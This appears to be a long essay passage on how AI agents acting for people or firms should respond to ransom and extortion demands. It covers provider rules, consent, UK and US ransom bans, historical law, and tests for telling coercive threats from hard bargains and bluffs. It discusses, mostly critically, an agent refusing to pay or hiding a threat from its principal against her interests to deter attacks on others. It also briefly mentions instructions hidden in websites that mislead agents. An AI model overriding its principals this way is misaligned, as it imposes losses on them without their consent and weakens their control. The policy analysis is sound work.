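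The provider and the firm would have to agree on the amount of compensation beforehand, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the firm had given in and paid. A firm that expects compensation might also neglect its backups, although the provider could prevent this by checking them. It is much harder to compensate someone whose private photographs a stranger has published. Courts do award money for distress, as Mrs. Crisci's case shows, but many people would rather keep the photographs private than receive the money. A provider that can't make up for a loss has a weaker claim to decide that the user should bear it.

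### Boards and employers

When a principal is an organization, somebody has to speak for it. According to ACC's reprint of the Model Rules, a lawyer for an organization ordinarily deals with the appropriate officials, since informing every member is often impossible. A board can therefore decide that the company will lose its own files rather than pay a criminal. Shareholders and staff may suffer, but deciding how the company bears its losses is part of a board's job.

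A board's authority is weaker when most of the harm would fall outside the company. PowerSchool held records belonging to students and teachers who had no vote on whether it should pay a ransom. If a company in its position refuses in order to discourage attacks on other companies, it saves the ransom, the other companies get whatever deterrence results, and the students suffer if the hacker publishes their records. The students can reasonably be suspicious of a decision that harms them and saves the company money.

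Such a company could agree on the policy beforehand with its customers, which for PowerSchool were schools. It could tell them how it would respond to a threat to publish their data, how the students might be harmed, and how it would help them. The schools would still be deciding for students, but they have more reason than the company to consider the students' interests, and parents can at least complain to them.

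Employers have a similar conflict when they provide assistants for their staff. Suppose the stranger with the private photographs writes to an employee's work address, which her employer's AI assistant screens. The employer might want all its agents to refuse threats so that nobody targets its staff. Lawyers face the same kind of conflict when an employer or insurer pays for someone else's defense. Under the Model Rules, the client must give informed consent and the payer must not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, because payers often want to spend as little as possible.

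By the same reasoning, the employer may decline to spend $2,000 of its own money to keep the employee's photographs from being published. But it shouldn't instruct the assistant to delete the message before she sees it, or to stop her from paying with her own money. Those instructions would make her bear the risk of publication without her agreement, and perhaps without her knowing she had a choice.

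### What a provider may decide for everyone

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes root-level rules that users and developers can't override and defaults that they can. OpenAI expects that some defaults won't suit every user or context. If a no-concession policy were a default, the owner of the small firm could switch it off when the ransom note arrived. Making it a root-level rule would prevent that and give gangs more reason to believe the policy would hold, but it would also rule out an exception for the hospital.

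In its account of misaligned goals, OpenAI discusses third parties mainly as a source of error. Someone might mislead the assistant, for instance with malicious instructions hidden in a website, and the assistant should guard against this by carefully following the chain of command, OpenAI's order of priority among instructions. A gang that has really locked the owner's files may not be misleading anyone. The chain of command still helps, because it directs the agent to follow the owner's requests rather than the gang's demands. But it doesn't settle whether to pay if the owner has never mentioned ransoms.

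Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution that it wants Claude to help both society and the people it works with or on behalf of. For most tasks, these aims don't conflict. But when the small firm's agent refuses to pay a ransom in order to protect other firms, it helps society by making its own principal worse off. The general aim of helping both doesn't determine how much worse off the agent may make its principal.

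Anthropic prefers judgment to fixed rules in most situations. It says rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but the people who write them can't anticipate every case, and a model may follow them too rigidly. The company reserves hard constraints, which Claude should never break, for some especially high-stakes behaviors. Both the benefits and the risks of rules are unusually large for ransoms. An agent that decides case by case is less predictable and so deters threats less, but a rule against paying may cost a hospital $10 million when it goes wrong.

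A provider that adopts a rule should tell people about it. OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. A secret rule would also fail to deter threats, which is its purpose. The provider might still keep its exceptions private so that gangs can't exploit them, but a firm can't consent to a risk without knowing roughly when the agent would refuse on its behalf.

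A sentence buried in the terms of service isn't enough to show that a principal has agreed to bear the consequences of refusal. The New York committee doubted that clients could give informed consent even after a lawyer had explained the arrangement, and few people read software contracts carefully. The provider also shouldn't simply disclaim responsibility for the results. The Model Rules forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance unless the client is independently represented in making the agreement.

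A provider can more easily justify limiting what its own agent will do. Lawyers may exclude methods they find repugnant or imprudent if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. A provider could similarly offer an agent that never sends money to extortionists but always tells the principal about a threat at once. This would be less convenient for the owner of the small firm, but she could still pay the gang herself or hire a specialist to do it. The rule deters fewer threats, because the gang can still hope to persuade her to pay, but no one has to consent to a $1,000,000 loss.

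### Asking the principal

The obvious way to handle most of these difficulties is for the agent to ask the owner. The owner knows things that the agent may not, such as whether the firm could survive another week offline or whether she could live with having paid criminals. If the agent asks, it also doesn't have to guess what she would have wanted. A lawyer would ordinarily do the same with a settlement offer.

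But asking the owner gives the threatener what he wants most, the attention of a frightened person who can pay. If the agent passes on every ransom note, a gang needs to predict only the owner's answer, and the agent's firmness no longer matters. In the earlier example, attacks made money if more than a quarter of victims paid. Owners would save $400,000 by paying, so far more than a quarter might agree.

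Asking the principal about a threat loses less deterrence if the threatener could have reached the principal anyway. A ransomware gang can display its note on every screen in the office, and the stranger with the photographs can send them to the user's sister. In both cases the agent gives up little by asking, because keeping the threat from the principal wouldn't have protected anyone for long. But if the supplier deals only with the manufacturer's purchasing agent, and the manufacturer has told that agent to reject ultimatums, passing each one to a nervous production manager could undo the policy.

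An agent might withhold a threat for the principal's own good. The Model Rules sometimes allow a lawyer to delay bad news when the client is likely to react imprudently, but never for the lawyer's convenience or someone else's benefit. By the same standard, the assistant might spend ten minutes checking whether the stranger's photographs are genuine before it wakes the user, but it shouldn't hide the message until after midnight in order to help protect other users by refusing.

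How the assistant asks her to decide also matters. If it only tells her that her photographs will appear online at midnight unless she pays $2,000, it repeats the threat in the stranger's own terms. It should also tell her that he may keep copies, may ask for more money, and gains nothing by publishing the photographs. It could suggest that she call a friend or the police before deciding. The decision remains hers, and she may be less likely to pay out of panic.

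Asking the owner before any threat arrives avoids much of the panic. When the small firm installs the agent, she could choose whether it should refuse all ransoms, consult her about each one, or pay up to a fixed amount if nobody answers. She may choose carelessly, so the agent should show her what each choice would mean for her firm and ask again every year. Most people who haven't thought about it should probably start with an agent that consults them. They can still switch to a policy of refusing later, whereas someone whose agent has already refused a real threat may not be able to undo the damage.

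Sometimes nobody will answer the agent before the deadline. Lawyers may act without consulting a client when a decision can't wait, as can happen during a trial, but that exception covers how to pursue the client's aims. The client still decides whether to settle. If the principal has left no instructions, the agent should ask for more time and keep trying to reach her, but it shouldn't pay.

What an agent does when it can't reach its principal also affects how threateners behave. If agents paid in that situation, a stranger would send his demand at three in the morning and set a deadline of four. If they don't pay without permission, he has to give the principal time to wake up and read the message to have any chance of getting the money. Some threateners won't know this, so some principals will still wake to find their photographs online. A principal who would rather pay than risk that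 can authorize the agent in advance to spend a limited amount while she is asleep.

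## Refusal imposed by law

A principal can authorize her agent to pay a ransom without consulting her, but a legislature can prohibit both of them from paying. The usual reason for such a ban is that ransoms fund attacks on other people, who have no say in whether the victim pays.

On the earlier figures, paying saves the small firm an average of $400,000, but its $200,000 ransom could fund four more attacks at $50,000 each. If each attack costs its victim $600,000, paying does more harm than good once every three payments cause more than two extra attacks, even if all of them hit strangers. A legislature has to count the attacks on strangers that a loyal agent ignores.

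A law can also succeed where voluntary policies fail, because a ban that people obey stops any owner from paying while relying on the others to refuse.

The argument is much weaker for the hospital described earlier, which saves an average of $9.3 million by paying. Its payment would have to cause more than 15 extra attacks on firms like the small one before the harm to others outweighed that saving. Yet hospitals are among the first organizations Britain plans to ban from paying.

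### Britain's planned ban

On 3 December 2026, the British government announced a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) lists hospitals, schools and councils, and infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. Central government already had a policy of not paying ransoms. The new law would also bind private companies that run infrastructure, according to Libnanews' *Rançongiciels : Londres veut interdire aux hôpitaux et aux écoles de payer*.

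According to the BBC, as cited in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, the ban will apply even if criminals only steal data and threaten to publish it, and organizations that pay anyway will face sanctions, including fines. Victims lose relatively little by being barred from paying in stolen-data cases, because a criminal's promise to delete the data is worth so little.

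Medium and large businesses outside the ban may still pay ransoms. They will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and notify the authorities if they pay, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. The government will encourage smaller businesses to report voluntarily, and plans to spend £90 million helping small and medium-sized businesses defend against and respond to attacks. It intends to include the ban and the reporting duty in its National Security Bill, and promised more measures in a National Cyber Action Plan due later in December.

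Infosecurity Magazine notes that the government gave no timetable for the ban and didn't explain how it would enforce it. The government also didn't mention a 2025 proposal that would require victims not covered by the ban to notify it before paying. Under that proposal, described in the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), officials could block a payment that might reach sanctioned criminals or break terrorist finance law. If they didn't block it, the victim would decide whether to pay, but officials would not be approving the payment.

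The government also hasn't settled who might be exempt. A year before the announcement, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said there would be "national security exemptions", according to Rankiteo's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*. In the 2025 consultation, 43% of respondents wanted exceptions and 40% didn't. Those in favor were mostly worried about critical services, national security and threats to life. But an exemption for threats to life would give gangs a reason to look for victims whose systems keep people alive.

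For security reasons, the British government won't publish its full list of critical infrastructure, though it will tell each organization on the list, according to Novosti Mira's *Лікарням, школам і електростанціям у Британії заборонять платити викуп хакерам* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the BBC's. This secrecy is a problem for a policy of deterrence. Every gang can work out that a public hospital is forbidden to pay, but it may not realize that the same is true of an obscure company that controls part of the power grid. That company would face the consequences of refusing without the protection it might have if gangs knew about the ban.

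### American bans and sanctions

According to TechRound, Britain's ban would be the first to cover a whole country's public services, but North Carolina and Florida already have similar laws, and there is little data on their results. North Carolina's 2021 law forbids state agencies and local governments from paying, or even communicating with, criminals who have encrypted their data and demanded a ransom. Florida's 2022 law forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand.

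Laws that ban public bodies from paying ransoms raise the fewest questions about authority. A legislature that forbids a county to pay is deciding how its own officials may use public money, much as a board decides for its company. Some of the harm falls on residents whose records the criminals publish, but those residents can at least vote for their legislators.

Sanctions law instead restricts who may receive money, and it can apply to any payer, including a private person. Britain has imposed sanctions on 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. In the United States, a payer may owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know that the recipient was under sanctions. This is hard on victims, since gangs rename themselves and hide their members' identities. Sanctions also give a gang a good reason to pose as a new one.

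### Ships and kidnappings

Parliament once stopped agents from paying ransoms at their principals' expense. Before that, when an enemy captured a merchant ship in the eighteenth century, the master could agree to buy it back and bind the owners to pay. He often gave the captors hostages. The owners might be hundreds of miles away and not learn of the agreement until the bill arrived.

Parliament banned the ransoming of British ships in 1782. The preamble to the act, *Prohibiting the Ransoming of Ships*, cites "great Abuses" and reason to think that ransoming did British subjects more harm than good overall. Anyone who ransomed a British ship, or agreed to, would forfeit £500 to whoever sued for it. The ban applied to owners as well as masters, so a master couldn't lawfully ransom a ship even with the owner's permission.

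The act also voided every ransom agreement, which may have mattered as much as the fine. A captor who let a ship go in return for a promise of payment needed a way to collect it. If English courts wouldn't enforce the promise, he had less reason to accept it. A modern ban can't use this method against ransomware gangs, because they collect payment before handing over the decryption key.

Parliament exempted masters who couldn't have heard about the law. The exemption lasted two months after the act passed for those sailing from foreign ports in Europe, and four months for those sailing from farther away. In 1798 a French privateer captured the *Prince Adolphus*, a Post Office mail ship, and its ransom required an amendment to a bill then before Parliament.

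Under a 1991 Italian law meant to stop families from paying kidnappers, prosecutors could have a court freeze the assets of the kidnapped person, their spouse, and relatives living in the same household. A judge could still authorize a ransom payment that the police controlled as part of an investigation.

Freezing a family's assets has an advantage over fining them afterward, because it can prevent a ransom payment without punishing frightened people. But it works only if the authorities learn about the kidnapping before the family pays, which gives a family that wants to pay a strong reason not to call the police. Even when the assets are frozen, a rich friend can lend the family the money.

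### What three courts decided

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered in *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993) whether the state could forbid people to pay kidnappers. It ruled that a law violates the constitution if it criminalizes reasonable efforts to protect one's own life and liberty or another person's. It reasoned that a kidnapped person's relatives and friends act out of necessity, a defense that lawmakers can't simply set aside. The court added that even a ban without criminal penalties would be unconstitutional. It thought such a ban would be as absurd as forbidding people to die or fall ill, because someone who pays a ransom acts against her will, or at least under duress.

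In September 1977 the Red Army Faction, a far-left terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of West Germany's employers' association, and demanded the release of imprisoned members. Schleyer's son asked the German Constitutional Court to order the government to comply. The court agreed that the state had a duty to protect Schleyer's life, but it held that the state owed this duty to all its citizens and that the authorities had to choose how to fulfill it in each case. It reasoned that if the constitution required a particular response, terrorists could predict what the state would do, and the state could no longer protect its citizens effectively. The court refused the order on 16 October, and the kidnappers killed Schleyer two days later.

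The rule that Schleyer's son wanted would have made concessions predictable, which gives kidnappers a reason to take more hostages. A predictable refusal takes that reason away, unless the kidnappers mainly want publicity. The court's concern about predictability is therefore a weaker argument against a fixed ban on paying than its other point, that the authorities need to be able to respond to the circumstances of each case.

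In England, the question arose in *Masefield AG v Amlin Corporate Member* (2011), an insurance dispute over cargo on a ship seized by pirates. ICLR's *Piracy in the Gulf between law and morality* reports that Lord Justice Rix found "no universally recognised principle of morality" that would lead a court to treat paying the ransom as unacceptable. English judges may invoke public policy only when the harm to the public is practically indisputable. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Public policy and the payment of ransoms* reports that Rix noted Parliament's repeal of the 1782 act. He also read the act as covering only British ships taken by the King's enemies, although its wording extends to ships taken by anyone "committing Hostilities" against British subjects.

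The Colombian court was protecting families who wanted to save someone's life, while the German case concerned a government that had to consider future victims and the court protected that government. Rix was deciding whether judges should forbid ransoms that Parliament had not forbidden. A law that stops a council from buying back its parking records seems compatible with the reasoning in all three cases.

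A public hospital is harder to classify. If locked systems endanger patients, the people who want to pay are trying to save lives, as the Colombian families were. But the hospital is also part of the state, and according to the German court, the state must consider everyone it has a duty to protect. The Colombian reasoning would be a stronger objection if the government stopped a patient's family from paying with their own money.

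### Harm to strangers

These rulings do not settle whether paying is morally wrong. The political philosopher Jeffrey Howard addresses part of that question in *Kidnapped*, an article on whether governments should pay ransoms to terrorists who kidnap their citizens. Similar considerations apply to companies and individuals who pay criminals.

The case against paying is that the money helps the criminals harm someone else. If the small firm's owner could recover her files only by giving the gang a password to a school's computers, most people would think she shouldn't. A ransom helps the gang less directly, but it too may lead to an attack on a school, and the pupils matter just as much if nobody yet knows which school.

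The owner could reply that the gang is responsible for what it does next. We don't usually blame a mugging victim for what the mugger buys with the money. She is also trying to prevent a serious harm already under way, whereas her ransom may make little difference to a gang with plenty of other income.

This reply is stronger for small payments than for large ones. UnitedHealth paid $22 million over the attack on Change Healthcare, which would fund 440 more attacks at $50,000 each, so it could hardly claim that its money would make no difference. But UnitedHealth also had far more at stake than the small firm, so the size of the payment doesn't show that it was wrong to pay.

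People who do wrong under threat may deserve to be excused, but an AI agent can't claim this excuse as easily. The owner may pay in a panic, but her agent presumably isn't panicking, and its provider had months to consider how it should respond. The agent would have to argue instead that paying was justified. The Colombian court's appeal to necessity is more useful here than its point about duress, because someone who isn't frightened can still act to prevent a greater harm.

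Even if paying is usually wrong, the law should not necessarily forbid it. A ban makes a few victims bear large losses so that other people are safer. Governments sometimes impose such losses, for instance when they destroy healthy animals to contain an infection, but they often compensate the farmers. The British announcement includes no compensation for organizations that obey the ban. A government that stops a hospital from paying should at least be ready to treat the hospital's patients elsewhere.

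### Objections to a ban

A fine for paying a ransom punishes someone whom criminals have already harmed. James Neilson, a sales executive at the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the British ban risks criminalizing desperate victims, or leaving those who obey with long and costly disruption. Respondents to the consultation had similar worries, but 44% supported civil penalties for breaking the ban and 31% supported criminal penalties.

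The objection is strongest against punishing individual staff. A council that pays after a warning can reasonably face a fine, but the technician who sent the money at her manager's request probably shouldn't go to prison. In the consultation, 64% of responding organizations said the organization alone should be legally responsible under the separate scheme for checking payments, and only 11% chose a named individual. Blocking a payment before it leaves the bank, as Italy's freezing of assets was meant to do, would make punishment less necessary.

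Another objection is that gangs will attack whoever can still pay. Respondents to the consultation warned that if the rules applied only above a certain threshold, criminals might adjust their demands to stay below it or attack smaller businesses more often. But Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, says in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025) that most ransomware criminals are opportunists and probably won't consider a limited British ban when choosing targets.

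These criticisms can't both be true of the same gang. If a gang attacks every computer with a certain flaw, a ban won't move it from hospitals to shops, but it won't protect hospitals either. If the gang chooses its victims carefully, the ban may protect hospitals while making shops more attractive targets. That shift could still be worthwhile, since nobody is likely to die when a shop closes for a week, though shop owners might disagree because they would bear the losses.

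MacColl thinks a complete ban would probably be needed to make criminals take notice. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* listed one among its options. But participants in a RUSI workshop estimated that British victims are probably only a single-digit percentage of victims worldwide, according to Help Net Security. If they are 5%, and half of all victims pay, a complete ban that every British victim obeyed would reduce the share of victims worldwide who pay only to 47.5%. In the earlier example, attacks made money as long as more than a quarter of victims paid, so a gang that ignored nationality would keep attacking. Evidence from real bans would be needed to tell whether they have reduced attacks.

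A ban that covers hospitals but not their suppliers would leave a further gap, because a gang could threaten the same patients by attacking a company that is still free to pay. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs medical tests for British hospitals, and hospitals in south-east London had to postpone operations and appointments. In the consultation, 62% of respondents wanted the ban to include suppliers, and 27% didn't. Some pointed out that supply chains are hard to define and that small suppliers may struggle to obey the same rules. The government said it would explore how to deal with suppliers.

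A ban may also lead victims to pay in secret. They might describe the ransom as a consultant's fee or pay through a foreign subsidiary, which is why some respondents asked whether the law would reach companies abroad. Victims who hide payments can't easily ask the police for help, and investigators lose information they could use to catch the gang. The gang can also threaten to reveal the illegal payment unless the victim pays more.

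Mandatory reporting gives a victim who intends to break the ban a reason to hide the attack as well as the payment, even though it is meant to make secrecy harder. Some respondents to the consultation feared that penalties would lead victims to conceal incidents for this reason. The government could reduce the problem by separating help from punishment, so that a hospital could report an attack and get immediate support before anyone has decided whether to pay. However, a consultation can't show how many victims would break the ban, particularly since its respondents were self-selected.

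### What a ban changes for the agent

This table shows how the British plan would apply to different principals, assuming that the government enacts it as announced.

| Principal | May it pay a ransomware gang? | Must it report the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Public hospital | No, unless exempt | Unclear |
| Large private power company | No, unless exempt | Yes |
| Large manufacturer | Yes, unless sanctions forbid it | Yes |
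| Small firm | Yes, unless sanctions forbid it | No, but the government encourages it |

If an agent serves a hospital, the law largely settles who may authorize refusal. The hospital's managers can't instruct the agent to pay, and the agent needn't work out whether paying would be cheaper. It can also truthfully tell the gang that payment is illegal, which is more convincing than citing a policy the managers could quickly reverse. The hospital can make the refusal more convincing still by removing the agent's access to any account it could pay from.

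The agent can still test the backups, alert the staff and help move urgent work to other hospitals, all of which matter more when a decryption key isn't available. But it shouldn't assume that it may negotiate for time. Under North Carolina's law, even replying to the ransom note could be illegal, so a public body there should make sure its agent doesn't answer such messages automatically.

The agent also has to know that the ban applies to its principal. A provider won't always know which of its customers are covered, especially if the list of infrastructure operators is secret. Each operator should therefore put the restriction in its agent's instructions before an attack. An operator can change those instructions the same day, whereas the ship masters of 1782 had months to hear about the new law.

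An agent serving the small firm has more freedom under the British plan, because the owner can still choose between paying and refusing. The agent should follow her instructions as before, but it should try to find out who will receive the money. If it can't rule out a gang under sanctions, it should get legal advice before paying. An agent serving a large manufacturer should also record when it discovered the attack, because the 72 hours start then. The plan doesn't cover the supplier's ultimatum, since a threat to stop deliveries isn't a cyberattack.

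If the government revives its proposal to require notice before payment, an owner could no longer authorize her agent to pay a gang immediately while she slept. The agent would have to report that she intended to pay, then wait for officials to decide whether to block the payment. Some respondents to the 2025 consultation asked how long that would take, and others were concerned because ransom decisions are urgent. Gangs would have to set longer deadlines for owners to be able to pay them legally.

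Providers may themselves be liable. The British government discussed with industry who would be liable if a bank processed a victim's illegal ransom payment, and said it was still exploring the question. The same question arises for a company whose agent sends the money. Colombia's 1993 kidnapping law went further, setting a prison term of one to five years for anyone who knowingly took part in a transaction meant to fund a ransom. The Constitutional Court struck down wording in that provision the following year, according to the annotated text published by Función Pública, the Colombian civil service department.

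## Telling a coercive threat from a hard bargain, a warning or a bluff

A policy of refusing all coercive threats is harder to apply than a ban on ransomware payments. Most people would recognize a ransomware demand, but people also set deadlines and walk away from deals in ordinary business. The supplier and the manufacturer reached a deadlock because each company's agent mistook the other's idea of a fair price for extortion. An agent with a no-concession policy needs a way to avoid this mistake.

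### Worse off than what?

Threats and offers can use the same words. Scott Anderson, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion, observes that a robber or a drug company could say "your money or your life." The robber would harm someone who was otherwise safe, while the company would leave a sick person as she was. To tell a threat from an offer, we have to compare what happens if the recipient refuses with a baseline, the situation she would be in without the proposal.

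Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion", which shaped much of the later debate, describes this baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and proposes to spare him a beating if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner shouldn't beat him at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

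The supplier's price rise can be a poorer offer rather than a threat, even though it leaves the manufacturer worse off than last year. An ethics handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives a merchant's price rise as an example. Demanding the higher price would be a threat if the supplier had already promised to deliver at the old price until December, because the manufacturer would be entitled to those deliveries and stopping them would leave it worse off than it ought to be.

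The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed letting the principal's preferences set the baseline every time. Anderson objects that a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay would then count as coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity. An AI agent too eager to take its principal's side could easily make the same mistake.

In *Coercion*, the usual starting point for current work, Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition makes sense when a court is deciding whether to enforce a contract signed under pressure. It is less useful for a no-concession policy, since an agent should also refuse extortion that threatens only trivial harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself thought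 that the right baseline for judging whether someone is worse off depends on what is at issue.

Blackmail is a difficult case for this approach because the threatened act may be proper. Suppose a stranger says he will report the small firm's owner for tax fraud unless she pays him. If she is guilty, a report would leave her no worse off than she ought to be. Kiener notes that some philosophers still count such proposals as illegitimate, because the blackmailer should not make the report depend on his demand.

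Mathematical theories of bargaining have a similar problem. They need a disagreement point, the result if the parties fail to agree, to determine how to divide the gains from agreement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which concerns compromise without bargaining, discusses two candidates. One is the equilibrium the parties would reach without a compromise. The other is the "threat point", where each party chooses what it would do after a disagreement in order to improve its bargaining position. Starting from the threat point can produce bargains that are worse than the equilibrium without a compromise. An agent that accepts the threat point as its starting point lets the other side's threats affect the terms of the agreement.

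### Would they do it anyway?

To deter threats, the agent needs to know why the other party would carry them out. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) contrasted a shop that says it will match a rival's price cut with a driver who says he will ram any car that doesn't give way. The shop may only be announcing what would then be in its interest. The driver has no interest in ramming the car, either before or after the other driver refuses, and makes the threat only because it might work.

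The agent can ask whether the other party would still carry out the action, for its own benefit, if no concession were possible. If so, refusing won't discourage it. If not, the demand is a coercive threat, and refusing may deter it. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an online discussion of how to define the term, notes that we want threateners to choose someone else but want traders to choose us.

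The question must also rule out concessions by later victims. Schelling recognized that people sometimes carry out a threat to make later ones more credible. A ransomware gang, for example, may publish one victim's files to frighten others into paying, but it would gain nothing from their fear if nobody ever paid.

#### Landlords, suppliers and strikers

A landlord who sends an eviction notice over unpaid rent usually passes this test. If eviction costs him $3,000 and a new tenant would pay $2,000 a month, he recovers the cost within two months. But if the tenant pays on time and he threatens to evict her unless she withdraws a complaint about the heating, he is making a coercive threat, because he would be giving up a good tenant to silence her. This is true even if both notices have the same wording.

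Whether the supplier's ultimatum is coercive depends on its other customers. In the earlier example, it would make $500,000 from the contract at a 5% price increase and $600,000 at 10%. If it has no other buyer, it loses $500,000 by walking away from 5%, so its ultimatum is coercive. If another buyer would bring in $550,000, it would walk away from 5%. But it would accept 8%, which would bring in about $560,000, so the manufacturer's agent should make a counteroffer even if the supplier says it won't consider one.

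Strikes usually fail the test. Workers lose about 4% of a year's pay in a two-week strike, and they wouldn't give that up if their employer couldn't raise wages. Yet workers don't owe their employer labor at whatever wage it offers, and many people think strikes are legitimate. Each side may also think the other is extorting it. In the online discussion, a commenter gives the example of a firefighters' strike in which the union and the city accuse each other of endangering the public.

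Governments make threats like this too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. Punishing someone costs money and can't bring back a victim who has died, but most people benefit from having the law. It would be absurd for an agent to apply the test to its principal's parking fines and refuse to pay them because they exist only to change her behavior.

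#### Lawsuits

Suppose a former customer claims $100,000 from the small firm, and suing would cost him $30,000. If he thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, he expects to gain $40,000 in court and would sue even if the firm could never settle. If he thinks his chance is 5%, he expects to lose $25,000, so his only reason to sue is to extract a settlement. This kind of suit, called a nuisance suit, can work because defending the case might cost the firm $40,000, twice as much as a $20,000 settlement.

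The dividing line is a 30% chance of winning, by the customer's own estimate. If he sincerely but wrongly puts his chance at 40%, he will go to court even if the firm refuses his demand, and the firm will have to pay for a trial. The agent should ask to see his evidence before deciding that he is an extortionist.

The test gives the wrong answer for a small but clearly valid claim. A customer to whom the firm owes $5,000 wouldn't spend $30,000 on a trial if he had no hope of a settlement. Schelling lists a threat to bring an expensive suit for small damages alongside threats to start a price war. But the firm owes the money, so its agent should pay. Otherwise the firm could cheat anyone whose claim was too small to justify the cost of a trial.

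#### The private photographs

The stranger would gain nothing by publishing the photographs, so his threat is coercive. A former partner who wants to humiliate the user may be different, because she might enjoy publishing them. Paying her might prevent publication, while refusing won't. However, a commenter in the online discussion points out that someone could deliberately become sadistic so that his threats looked like offers to refrain from something he would enjoy.

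A workable policy needs both a test of motive and a view of what people owe each other. The agent can identify coercive threats by asking whether the other party would still do what it threatens if that couldn't influence the principal. The principal can then limit the policy to threats of harm she shouldn't have to bear.

| Demand | Would they act if nobody could concede? | Would the act wrong the principal? | Should the policy cover it? |
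|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction for unpaid rent | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier with a better buyer | Yes | Only if it breaks a contract | No |
| Supplier with no other buyer | No | Only if it breaks a contract | Only if it breaks a contract |
| Strike over pay | Usually not | Usually not | No |
| Large lawsuit with merit | Yes | No | No |
| Nuisance suit | No | Yes, if the plaintiff knows his claim is hopeless | Yes |
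| Leak of private photographs | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

When the policy doesn't cover a demand, the agent can still refuse it, but the reason should be that the terms are bad for its principal. It can also keep bargaining. For the supplier with no other buyer, accepting unfair terms only some of the time is a better fit than always refusing them.

### Disguised threats

A threatener who knows about the policy has good reason to disguise his demand, perhaps as a warning. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, explains that a person who warns someone about a third party's plans reports a danger that already exists, whereas a threatener creates one. A security consultant who tells the small firm that criminals are about to exploit a flaw in its software may be doing it a favor, even if he charges to fix the flaw, or he may be working with the criminals.

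To tell a warning from a threat, the agent can check whether its principal could avoid the danger without the person who reported it. Suppose a man tells a firm that it has a security flaw. If any competent engineer can fix the flaw, the firm doesn't depend on him. If he says that only a payment to him will stop an attack, and can't explain why, the agent should treat his message as a threat.

Another disguise is a fixed rule. Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can no longer persuade him to pay more, because any higher price plus the forfeit would cost him more than the house is worth to him. The supplier does much the same if it sends an agent with no authority to go below a minimum price.

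The manufacturer's agent should ask who set the minimum and whether they would have set it if customers never gave in. A landlord who evicts anyone three months behind on rent has a reason for his rule even if threats of eviction never work, because he wants tenants who pay. A supplier that adopts a rule against counteroffers the day before a negotiation probably wants to prevent counteroffers. If the agent gives in to such rules, suppliers will write more of them.

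Someone can usually change the rule. In the case of the house, Schelling suggests the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The manufacturer's agent can likewise ask to speak to the sales director. The agent can also help the supplier concede without admitting that it has broken its rule, perhaps by accepting the listed price in return for free delivery. Schelling thought negotiators often needed an excuse of this kind.

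Threateners also send messengers who have no power to negotiate. A refusal can still teach the sender something, because the messenger will report it. This is true even if the messenger sincerely says that arguing with him is useless, or the agent feels sorry for him. The agent should judge the demand by the sender's motives. If there is no sender, as when a storm closes a port, there is nobody to deter and the agent should limit the damage.

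Principals can use the same tactics defensively. Schelling describes tariff talks in which one country threatens to raise a third tariff unless it gets its way on cheese and automobiles. The threat fails if the other country's negotiators may discuss only those two tariffs. The manufacturer could similarly authorize its agent to discuss only the price and delivery of parts, so that the supplier can't use the negotiation to threaten it with damaging rumors. It has to tell the supplier about this limit beforehand because, as Schelling notes, being unavailable to receive a threat doesn't help once the sender has committed to it.

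Even a careful agent will make mistakes, because it can't see what the other side wants. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) points out that people often can't prove their motives even when they are desperate to. A tortured prisoner who knows no secrets has no way to convince his captors of that. Commercial claims are sometimes easier to verify. A supplier whose costs have risen can show audited accounts, though it may refuse because the accounts would also reveal its profit margin.

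### Bluffs

A threat is still a threat when the person making it doesn't intend to carry it out. Anderson compares a man who falsely says he is about to attack someone with a man who falsely says somebody else is. The first lie may well amount to assault, but it isn't clear that the second is a crime against the listener. A successful bluff also gains the bluffer as much as a sincere threat would, so a no-concession policy should cover both.

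Doubt about whether the threatener will act lowers the principal's expected loss from refusing. If the probability that he acts after a refusal is q, and the harm would be L, that expected loss is qL. The user with the private photographs would give $50,000 to prevent publication, and the stranger wants $2,000. If q is 3%, her expected loss from refusing is $1,500, which is less than the stranger's demand. She should refuse even if paying were certain to prevent publication, and even if she had no policy of refusing threats.

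To estimate q, the agent can use some of the conditions that Anderson thinks make a threat credible. It should consider whether the threatener is able to do the harm, whether he or people like him have done it before, and whether the target can easily prevent it. Muggers rarely have to prove that they are dangerous, because earlier muggers have done it for them. A stranger who signs his email with the name of a well-known ransomware gang is relying on its reputation in the same way.

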